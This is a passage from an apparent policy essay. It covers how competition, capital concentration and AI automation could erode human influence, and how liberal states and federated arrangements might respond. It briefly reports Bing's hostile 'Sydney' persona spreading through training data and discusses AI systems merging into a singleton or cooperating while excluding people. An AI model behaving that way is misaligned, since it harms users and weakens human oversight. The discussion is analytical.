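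The need for human workers has so far slowed this process. As Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, returns fall and wages rise. Once AI and robots can do all the work, this no longer happens, and whichever of the initially wealthy save the most end up owning almost everything. Trammell concludes that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous. In the example, a tax of a tenth of the expanders' output would keep the shares equal, provided the government didn't reinvest the money.

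Other protections are weaker. Secure property rights let the spenders keep what they own, but their share still falls, and their grandchildren may sell the land if somebody offers enough. A border that outsiders can't buy their way across would protect a community better. Strong defence also helps, because a small share may then be enough to hold off an attacker. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, the spenders are safe for about 480 years in the slower economy but only about 99 in the faster one. They stay safe for longer only if growth ends or the expanders accept a limit.

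Markets don't solve the problem either. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that competition might reward goodness, since companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy people in proportion to what they can pay. In the table's example, markets would therefore increasingly serve the expanders.

### The race to settle space

None of those protections covers resources that nobody owns yet, which include nearly all of the universe. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers spreading from star to star when nobody can enforce ownership of the empty ones. A colony grows for a while and then launches probes towards other stars, and the first probe to land at a star keeps it. Colonies differ in what they want and how they behave. After enough generations, the colonies at the frontier are descended from the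 fastest movers, whatever the first settlers cared about.

At the front, on average only one of the probes a colony launches survives to found another colony. If more than one regularly survived, some colonies could launch a little earlier or send their probes a little farther, accept slower growth in numbers, and pull ahead. Competition therefore uses up any slack. It also justifies putting enormous resources into sturdier probes. Suppose a trillion probes must set out for one to arrive, and the danger is the same everywhere along the route. Making each probe twice as tough reduces the number needed to a million, so a colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources per probe.

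Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fall behind hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. Much matter and energy would be left over, but the settlers this process selects would have little interest in it. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much matter and energy unused.

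The model depends on many generations of selection and on colonies that don't coordinate. Hanson acknowledges that he barely considers slower waves of settlers with different preferences, who might value what the first wave left behind. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* points out that his settlers make short hops. Probes that travelled much farther before stopping would go through few generations, so selection would have less effect.

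Settlers with better values could also copy the strategy, expanding at almost full speed and building good lives around a star only once the frontier had moved on. An instruction to do this would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. Even if it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years, or less than four days at light speed. Computers can check copies against each other, so the instruction need not mutate as genes do. The race also has to end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

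Nobody knows how much the settlers would have to burn in the meantime. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times the energy and gets a probe to its destination 0.9% sooner. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and shortens the trip by only 0.09%. These steeply diminishing returns suggest that a race needn't consume whole galaxies. But racers can also use energy to send more probes, or escorts to fight off rivals' probes, and it is much harder to say where that would stop.

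### Could competition produce good values?

If ruthless competitors won, their world might not be as empty as the word "locust" suggests. They would have to be brilliant engineers who never stopped learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and also thinks a locust world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure or beauty, and observes that agents who cooperate for advantage tend not to be kind to the weak.

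The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) begins with plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean but have stayed extremely diverse. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge argues that human values also arose from competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, which holds allies together, and anger, which motivates people to punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas like duty and justice. AI societies might develop similar values.

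He expects this only if agents have roughly equal power, dealings that can benefit both sides, a way to communicate, and memories long enough for reputations to matter. Their computing power must also be limited. People follow rules like "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft, and an AI that could work them out would have less use for the rule.

A standard example from game theory shows why equal power matters. Two traders each gain 3 from every honest exchange. A cheat gains 5 once, but the victim then refuses to cooperate and both get 1 per round from then on. If *w* is the chance that another round follows, honesty is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so honesty is the better choice whenever *w* is above one half. But if one trader is so strong that it gets 3 a round even when the other refuses to cooperate, it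 loses nothing by cheating and should always do so.

Reputation would also work badly over long distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who each agree to use some resources for the other's purposes. If Andy breaks the agreement, Earl will keep his own side of it for two million years before he finds out.

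Millidge describes how AIs might break the conditions. They might read each other's minds and so have little need for trust. They might merge instead of trading, or expand by sending out copies of themselves, without worrying about disloyalty as emperors did with their generals. He thinks this could lead to very large joint minds and perhaps eventually to a singleton, with one mind in charge of everything. This is a problem for anyone who hopes competition will keep values good, because competition might lead to its own end. Millidge replies that a mind formed by voluntary mergers would have to offer something its members could agree on, as liberal societies do. This seems right for the early members, who can refuse to merge, but less so for those still outside once the joint mind is stronger than all of them.

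Several readers of *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* objected that cooperation isn't the same as caring, because an agent that is friendly only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does. One said that companies keep agreements and have reputations, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another pointed out that humans cooperate well with each other but have harmed other species. Millidge mostly agreed. He claims that competition can produce goodness, as it did in humans, but not that it always will, and he accepts that AIs might cooperate with each other without including people. The human case is encouraging evidence of what is possible, but it is only one case, and the people judging the outcome are products of the same competition.

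### How much competition to prevent

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from agents with locust-like values. That could mean forbidding people to create such agents, or limiting how fast anyone expands into space, multiplies or builds up weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to picture their preferred version, but may get a totalitarian one, or one that resembles an old guild, incompetent and mainly interested in keeping newcomers out. A world this controlled could stop learning. The controls might also fail to limit competition, because rivalry would continue inside the controlling institution.

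One reply is that so much control may be unnecessary because defence in space is probably easier than attack. Stars are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever gets to one first might hold it easily. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence is easier at perhaps 80%, and reckons that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The estimate is a guess, and the commenter grants that the most efficient structures in space may be large, easy targets. Even if defence is easier, Forethought points out that strong defences would not prevent a wasteful race for unclaimed stars, and would protect a civilisation that was torturing its own inhabitants. They would also be useless if an experiment could set off destruction that spread at the speed of light to everything within reach, which physicists can't yet rule out.

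Someone in Carlsmith's audience proposed banning only locusts and sadists and leaving everyone else free. Carlsmith thought this might work if very few value systems turned out to have a competitive advantage, but somebody would have to check all the possibilities. Locusts are also likely to develop gradually. A company or state that at first pursues growth for the sake of something else can come to want growth for its own sake, and those that do may get ahead.

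The growth example suggests that banning the extreme case would achieve little. If the law forbade reinvesting everything, and the expanders reinvested 99%, the spenders' share after 500 years in the slower economy would be 10% instead of 8%. A limit on what any group may claim, such as a tax on capital or an agreed division of the unclaimed stars, would do more. It would also be less intrusive, because an inspector can count stars or factories without judging what their owners value. Enforcing it would still require some power to forbid. The limit would also have to cover everyone able to join the race, since a single exempt group could outgrow all the others.

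## Would liberal nation-states still work once AI does most of the work?

A free and decentralised future would still need someone to enforce a few limits, such as a tax on the fastest-growing groups or a ban on holding people captive. Nation-states do that job today. A liberal nation-state already concentrates a lot of power, because only its government may use force or license others to use it within its borders. This lets people with very different ways of life share a country without private armies. Courts limit the government's power by protecting individual rights, even against ministers. Opponents can organise, publish and win elections, and people who dislike the result can leave. States also compete for trade, skilled workers and military strength, which gives a badly run government reasons to change.

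The liberal nation-state is fairly new. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe it as a balance that depends on particular social and technological conditions. They cite van Noort's argument that industrial work made democracy more likely because a large industrial workforce was readier to protest and harder to suppress. If technology did help in this way, further technological change could upset the balance.

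### What governments need people for

| What a liberal state does | What it needs from people today | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Raises money | Taxes on wages and spending | AI companies could supply most of the revenue |
| Holds a monopoly of force | Soldiers and police, who can refuse orders | Autonomous weapons and surveillance could replace them |
| Applies the law | Officials and judges, who use their discretion | AI could draft, interpret and enforce rules |
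| Maintains markets | Workers and consumers | AI could do the work, and its owners most of the buying |
| Allows opposition | Voters, protesters and journalists | AI could shape opinion and predict protests |
| Lets people leave, and competes with other states | Skilled workers whom it would miss | Governments could compete for chips and energy instead |

Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A government therefore has selfish reasons to look after people. For example, if a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000, it gets back $15,000 at a 30% tax rate. If AI cuts that gain to $5,000, the government gets back only $1,500, and it will keep funding the schooling only if voters insist on it or officials care about children.

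Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence helped spread democracy. In their account, the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies after two generations. But dependence on skilled workers doesn't guarantee free politics. Singapore educated its people just as well, and one party has governed it since 1959.

The right to leave also gives people more leverage when their government needs workers. About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its rulers built the Berlin Wall largely because the country was losing too many workers. A government that relied on AI instead of workers could let its critics go and save the cost of supporting them. Other countries would have less reason to take them in, since newcomers would add little to the economy, so people with the right to leave might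 have nowhere to go.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to seize power. Their argument for this "gradual disempowerment" has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way formally, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and informally, because all three need human work and thought.
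3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken. A union can't threaten a strike if AI can do its members' jobs, and a vote counts for less if politicians rely on AI advice that nobody can follow.
4. Some incentives already reward harm, and AI will respond to them more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to the others.
6. In the end, people can't command resources or affect what happens, and may even struggle to stay alive.

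Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that makes people approve every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. People might still live well on investments or government payments while AI made more and more of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people couldn't afford land, energy or other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

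Culture also depends on people, because a belief that ruins its believers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. AI could keep spreading such a belief even if no humans held it. A mild early case is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

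People would probably turn to the state to fix problems in the economy and culture, but this could replace those problems with new ones. If the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people come to depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on their taxes. If it regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what people think. And if voters make more decisions directly, whoever can manipulate culture can influence the state more easily.

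Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts the systems they rely on, even if AI does not gain the control they lose.

The point about informal influence is valuable because no constitution guarantees that people will be needed. The last step is much less certain. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of newly unemployed voters might well interrupt it, as long as elections still decided who governed and soldiers were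 still human.

The order in which AI replaces different workers matters. If it replaces office workers long before soldiers and police, people will have time to demand new protections while the government still needs them. But they may not feel much urgency. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while automation is partial and then collapse before it is complete, so people could lose most of their bargaining power soon after their wages peak.

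### What oil wealth did to governments

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI with oil. The government of a "rentier state" gets most of its money from a resource rather than from taxing people's work, so it gains little by educating them. Drago and Laine think AI that replaces labour will be more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop, few organisations control it, and its owners don't need the public's work.

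One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

But resource-rich countries have turned out very differently from one another. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens, lists Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. That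 is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to whether rulers fear revolt. Those who face a credible threat provide public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt this incentive would last long under AI, because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the threat.

Oman remained an autocracy, so we can learn little about freedom from its success. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand avoided this decline. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable, honest officials when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

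Other researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over time, in some cases back to the 1800s, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over profits that foreign companies had previously kept.

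This is fairly encouraging about how established democracies would cope with losing taxes on labour. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and officials. Oil also runs out eventually, so even a state that lives on oil revenue has some reason to develop its people's skills. No government has yet stopped needing its people in every way at once, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen. And many countries have no leading AI company to tax, so they could lose their income from labour taxes without gaining anything like Norway's oil revenue.

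### Too much state or too little

Even a government that wanted to stay liberal could become too strong or too weak. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are both strong and keep pace with each other. If the state becomes stronger than society, it turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people. They call a state that is too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan".

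*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to place twelve countries on this map over time. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and Chile leaves with the 1973 coup and moves back toward it after 1990. This mostly matches the book, but the model was probably trained on discussions of the book, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

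Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do. This is illegal, but police usually overlook it at an empty junction. Automated enforcement would remove that leniency in other areas of life too. And if one centrally run AI system replaced thousands of officials, very few people would control what the government did.

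On the other side, people and companies could use AI to create false identities, complicated financial structures and more activity than any agency could follow. A government couldn't tax what it couldn't see people owned. Armed groups could also use AI to organise. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that adopts AI too slowly will let bad actors "run circles around" it.

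A state could also have too much power over some people and too little over others. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the American tax agency, which audits a high share of the poor families who claim a certain tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. Better AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich and take more account of poor families' circumstances. It could correct the imbalance or worsen it, depending on whom the agency decides to pursue.

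*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because outsiders can hack AI and rulers can't punish it or inspire it to loyalty or sacrifice. This may be true, but insecure rulers often become more repressive, and a democracy with automated police would have the same weaknesses.

### Shared ownership

The most direct way to replace lost wages is to give people a share of what AI earns. To see how large that share might have to be, suppose an economy produces $100,000 per person and people receive 60% of it as wages. AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, and the rest goes to the owners of capital.

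| Growth in output | Wages per person | Share of capital income needed to keep people at $60,000 | Share needed to keep 60% of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 58% | 58% |
| 3 times | $15,000 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 times | $50,000 | 1% | 58% |

If AI makes the economy much richer, protecting people's living standards would cost very little, so competition with other countries would put little pressure on a government to let its citizens starve. This counts against the bleakest version of gradual disempowerment, though people could still be priced out of land. Protecting people's influence over the economy would cost far more. If output were ten times today's, people with incomes of $60,000 would direct only 6% of all spending.

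It also matters who controls the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto, though the payments have continued. If people had no wages, a government that could cut their payments would have great power over them. Giving each citizen shares that the government can't withhold would be safer, but some people would sell theirs cheaply unless the law stopped them. Even owning assets may not preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started far ahead of entrepreneurs but lost power to them during the industrial revolution.

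### AI that works for citizens

Citizens could also have their own AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", models of individual citizens that could respond to consultations or even vote on their behalf. They think using a twin as a proxy would be reasonable if it represented the person accurately in 99% of cases.

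That may not be accurate enough for elections. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but if millions of twins run on the same model and their mistakes all favour one party, a 1% error rate shifts the gap between two parties by about two percentage points, enough to decide many close races. Bullock and colleagues also worry that people who hand over their political choices lose the chance to participate meaningfully in democracy. Delegates that advise people and leave the voting to them would largely avoid both problems.

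An excellent AI delegate could discover that a new law harms its owner, explain why, and find thousands of others in the same position. This would strengthen people's formal influence, such as through votes and lawsuits, but it would not make the government need them again.

### Limits on automated force

A constitution could require the state to keep relying on people in the roles where their refusal matters most. Suppose a government orders its forces to break up a peaceful protest and needs 60% of them to obey. If every soldier is human and half refuse, the order fails. If 20% of the force is robots that always obey, the robots and the obedient half of the humans make up 60% of the force, and the order succeeds. Even if 90% of the humans refused, the order would succeed if robots made up about 56% of the force.

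So a law that just required some humans in the force would not preserve this check. The law would have to cap the automated share at a low level, or require robots to refuse illegal orders, which means someone must decide which orders are illegal. A country would find it hard to keep a low cap on its whole army if a foreign rival had no cap. A cap on only the police and other forces used at home would weaken the country less in a war, but it would protect people only if the army couldn't turn its robots on them.

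### A constitution for four actors

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a more complete design, which treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and companies. They claim only that others already have to adapt to these systems' decisions, as when a fraud detector freezes a bank account, not that the systems are conscious or should have legal rights. The four actors compete over five kinds of power: economic power, physical force, accepted authority, control of information, and influence over how people interpret it.

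Their design borrows from James Madison, who helped to shape the US constitution, and divides authority between central and local bodies:

- Central bodies would investigate AI systems with the power to demand evidence. The law would require those who deploy AI to act in the interests of the people it affects, and would bar AI from decisions such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. The public would have AI infrastructure that no company controls.
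- Local communities could veto AI systems in their area. Humans could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and AI's authority to decide would expire unless someone renewed it.

Barring AI from some decisions is the most useful of these ideas against gradual disempowerment, because the state would still need human judges and officials. The examples leave out soldiers and police, whose ability to refuse orders matters even more. Public AI could free courts and citizens from dependence on a few companies, but if the head of government controlled it, it would strengthen the executive instead. A local veto protects people's freedom to live differently, though a town that used it might fall behind its neighbours.

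The design is weaker at explaining where people's power will come from. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list labour, consumer demand, voting and protest among the ways people exert power, and AI directly threatens the first two. Calling AI a separate actor can also hide the company or government that owns it. They acknowledge that they have not settled who is accountable when AI causes harm, and that a badly run version could produce committees that never decide anything. They also assume that a working liberal democracy already exists.

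One of their examples shows that ordinary politics can still reverse a bad use of AI. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams because of Covid and used an algorithm to grade students instead. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government replaced its grades with teachers' assessments. It could do so because there were still teachers who knew the students. A right to override AI is of little use unless the state keeps enough trained people to take over.

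## Which arrangements could hold many experiments, and how do they compare with nation-states?

Even the best constitution gives everyone in a country the same basic laws. People who want to live very differently may need a looser arrangement, such as many communities that each make their own rules under a few common ones. Political thinkers have worked out several versions of this idea, most without AI in mind, and disagree mainly about how much to leave to a central authority.

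### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's islands

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick lists several dozen people, including Buddha, Frank Sinatra, Emma Goldman and Ayn Rand, and says he thinks no one kind of life could be best for them all. His utopia is therefore "a framework for utopias", in which anyone may found a community, persuade others to join, and leave whenever they like. A community can be stricter than a state could justly be. For example, a commune may refuse to let members opt out of equal sharing, since they can live somewhere else.

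The common rules forbid communities from invading one another or seizing one another's people or property. A central authority enforces these rules, settles disputes and protects the right to leave. Nozick admits that protecting this right is complicated. A community may have paid for someone's training in return for a promise to use it there. It may also not want its children to hear about the sexually free community a hundred miles away, though Nozick thinks somebody must make sure the children know their alternatives. He has "nothing special to add" on how to control the central authority, beyond the usual ideas about federations and checks and balances.

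The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (1998), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, gives the centre even less to do. He argues that a liberal state should uphold a framework of law in which people can live together peacefully, and should be indifferent to whether any group flourishes or disappears. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares such a society to a sea full of islands. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that each association sets its own rules and enforces them on its members, and anyone who objects can leave. The associations don't have to be liberal. Kukathas gives the example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who has friends, skills and faith but knows little of the wider world, and who may be better off if nobody challenges his beliefs.

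In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, Kukathas (2001) imagines two societies that both forbid anyone to start using force. In the "Federation of Liberty", this rule stops outsiders from interfering in a community that has not attacked them, even if it holds slaves. Outsiders don't have to return slaves who escape, but they may not go in to free those still held. In the "Union of Liberty", the rule protects every individual, so outsiders may intervene. But then a single court must make the final decision on what liberty requires, and the most powerful groups will probably capture it. Kukathas sees no third option, and he prefers the Federation because he doesn't think any power should be beyond appeal.

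### Alexander's UniGov and the Ostroms' overlapping authorities

Scott Alexander, the blogger who defends Plan C, tries to combine Kukathas's variety with a strong central government in his Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In the thought experiment, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A united government, UniGov, commands a shared army but has only a few jobs. It stops wars, prevents communities from harming each other through pollution, and stops anyone from broadcasting to a community that doesn't want to listen.

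Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop them. UniGov is strictest about children, and every child takes a UniGov class about the other communities and how to leave their own. The class is a clever compromise between protecting a community's culture and letting people leave. But whoever writes it can influence every child in the world, so it would be an obvious target for capture.

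The political scientists Elinor Ostrom, who wrote about the fishing rota in Alanya, and her husband Vincent studied arrangements that already exist. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom recalls that he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren first applied the idea of polycentricity to American metropolitan areas, where many independent councils, school boards and police forces work side by side. Their 1961 definition, quoted in Tufts University's *Polycentrism*, describes centres of decision-making that are formally independent but compete, sign contracts, cooperate or turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, add that each centre has limited powers and all work under an overarching set of rules.

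Under polycentric governance, farmers who share a canal can set up a body to run it without founding a whole new society. Each of them still belongs to a town, a school district and a country. Leaving may mean changing one service or moving to the next town. Courts and higher levels of government enforce the common rules, which vary from place to place. Elinor Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* reports that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. This is the best evidence for any of the four designs. But farmers on one canal can usually see who is taking too much water, and it is much harder to see what happens in a distant laboratory. The political scientist McGinnis also warns against presuming that many decision-making centres will produce an orderly result.

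### What advanced AI changes

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026), Max Ramsahoye revises Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI. He describes such a world by how well each community preserves its own culture and how easily people and ideas cross its borders, and he wants both to be high. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one culture may take over everywhere. If cultures are strong but borders are closed, communities become sealed and their members can't leave. If both are low, he expects cultures to decay with nobody outside to revive them.

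AI could make it easier for one culture to take over others, through propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses or by giving one country enough power to impose its way of life on the rest. This could also happen gradually. A community that loses 1% of its members to the dominant culture each year, and doesn't replace them, has only 37% left after a century. Communities might respond by having AI check every message and visitor. But the defences that keep a hostile culture out also keep members in and prevent them from learning about alternatives, which Aaron Aggarwal's essay calls the "symmetry problem". A good outcome depends on making the defences selective, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

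One way to make them selective would be to let each person control their own filter. A community could block covert manipulation by default, but any adult could still read what they liked, write to outsiders and receive visitors. This would protect people who want to stay without trapping those who are curious. It would fail if AI became so persuasive that one honest conversation could convert anyone.

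Ramsahoye also warns that a state could create people whose values make them content there. This would defeat the right to leave even if no one were prevented from leaving. Nozick faced a version of this problem in a thought experiment where people imagine worlds and their inhabitants. He had to forbid them to imagine inhabitants who would most want to be slaves in their creator's world. After the transition, an enforcer might need a similar rule about how communities may design minds.

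Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation to hold the different cultures together, guaranteeing free movement and using AI representatives to argue for each culture. The federation would restrain cultures that try to expand. If AI made cultural attack easier than defence, he thinks it might have to exclude or even eliminate them. It would normally rely on voluntary cooperation, but could use targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that stopped people from leaving. Eliminating a culture would go far beyond keeping the peace, and a federation entitled to do it would have close to a general power to rule.

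He calls charter cities, new towns with their own laws, the closest thing today to a way of founding communities. They depend heavily on the state above them. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed such zones, and investors founded one, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. The Honduran congress repealed the law in 2022, and the supreme court struck it down in 2024. China promised Hong Kong fifty years of autonomy from 1997, then imposed a national security law on it in 2020.

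### How the designs compare with nation-states

In the table, "one enforcer" covers the designs of Nozick, Alexander and Ramsahoye, "no enforcer" means Kukathas's Federation, and "overlapping authorities" means the Ostroms' polycentric governance. The ratings are judgements.

| | Liberal nation-states | One enforcer | No enforcer | Overlapping authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping catastrophic acts | Good at home, weak abroad | Good if it can inspect everywhere | Poor | Good only if some body can act in time |
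| Preventing war | Fairly good among themselves | Good while it can defeat any attacker | Poor | Uncertain |
| Exit | Legal, but another state must let people in | Guaranteed | Nobody enforces it | Easy between towns, harder between countries |
| Voice | Strong | Optional inside communities | Optional | Strong in small bodies |
| Children and other dependants | Fairly good | Weak to strong, depending on the design | Very weak | Depends on the state around them |
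| Learning from others | Good but slow | Good if borders stay open | Patchy | Very good |
| Resistance to capture | Moderate, and other countries survive | Weak at the top | Strong at the top, weak inside communities | Fairly strong |

Most of these designs rely heavily on exit, and Alexander doubts that it works well. On Slate Star Codex he notes that Americans can move between fifty states with quite different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons. Jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. People do leave if they suffer enough. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. Southern employers noticed, and around 1916 the city of Macon, Georgia, demanded $25,000 for a licence to recruit workers for jobs elsewhere. But the migration helped the people who left much more than those who stayed, who lived under legal segregation until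 federal courts and the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 forbade it.

Exit may have even less effect after the transition, when newcomers would add little to most economies. Nozick expects communities to compete for people by offering each person nearly as much as that person adds, so those offers would shrink. He notes that people can also gain a lot from others' company without those others losing anything, so communities would still welcome people they liked, but unpopular people would have less bargaining power.

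Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, argue that people need the means to leave a community as well as a ban on holding them there by force. Norton wants everyone to have an education and some other way to support themselves. In a world where few people can earn a living, they would need an income they keep when they move between communities, and somebody would have to collect the money for it.

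Nation-states do better on voice, because people who stay can try to change the rules. For example, Swiss women gained the vote in national elections in 1971, but in April 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small canton, again voted to keep women out of cantonal politics. Switzerland's highest court overruled them that November. Under Alexander's rules, the women would instead have had a free ticket out. Nozick recognises that leaving is hard for someone who has put down roots in a community that later changes. He suggests that people could sign contracts when they join that entitle them to compensation if the rules change. Such contracts would protect people who foresee the change, but not their children, who never signed one.

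Children are the hardest group for any of these designs to protect, and nation-states also compromise on protecting them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. The great majority of Amish children later join the church, which could mean that they like the life or that they know no other. Norton thinks the state should intervene and "exit the child" when parents refuse medical care, but Kukathas's Federation has nobody to do this.

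Adults who can't support themselves are also at risk. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, objects that for many people who are old, sick or poor, Nozick's minimal state is "not so much a dream as a nightmare". His objection is much stronger if AI does nearly all the work, because anyone without property would be in the same position. Alexander's capital admits everyone, but that helps only if UniGov has enough money to support those who come.

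Several of these systems are good at learning from local experiments. China opened four special economic zones around 1980, including Shenzhen, and extended similar policies to fourteen coastal cities in 1984 after seeing results. In the United States, Massachusetts passed a health insurance law in 2006 that became a model for the national law of 2010. Both cases depended on officials who could see what was happening and wanted to copy it. Small independent communities can learn faster because they can copy their neighbours without waiting for a national government, but a community cut off from others can't learn much.

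Having many independent communities doesn't prevent war. The Holy Roman Empire had hundreds of territories and little central force, so the emperor had to ask one member to punish another. In 1607 he sent the Catholic Duke of Bavaria against the mainly Protestant town of Donauwörth after a religious riot. The duke occupied the town and kept it. This alarmed Protestant princes, who formed an alliance the next year. A decade later the Thirty Years' War began. A strong federation doesn't always prevent war either, as the American Civil War showed. Liberal nation-states have rarely fought each other, but no authority above them would stop them if they tried.

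### A laboratory that its neighbours fear

Suppose 300,000 people start a community devoted to medical progress. Its scientists alter bird flu viruses to learn which changes would let them spread between people, so they can make vaccines in advance. They put the chance of an escape that kills ten million people at one in 100,000 per year, or an average of 100 deaths a year. They expect the vaccines to save 2,000 lives a year. Their neighbours put the chance at one in 500, or an average of 20,000 deaths a year. Nobody can find out who is right by waiting, because even if the neighbours are, such an escape would happen only about once in 500 years.

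If this laboratory is inside a well-run nation-state, the government can stop it. In 2011, researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The American government stopped funding some research of this kind from 2014 to 2017 while it worked out new rules. It could do this easily because it was paying for the research. The pause did not cover privately funded work, but Congress could have passed a law that did.

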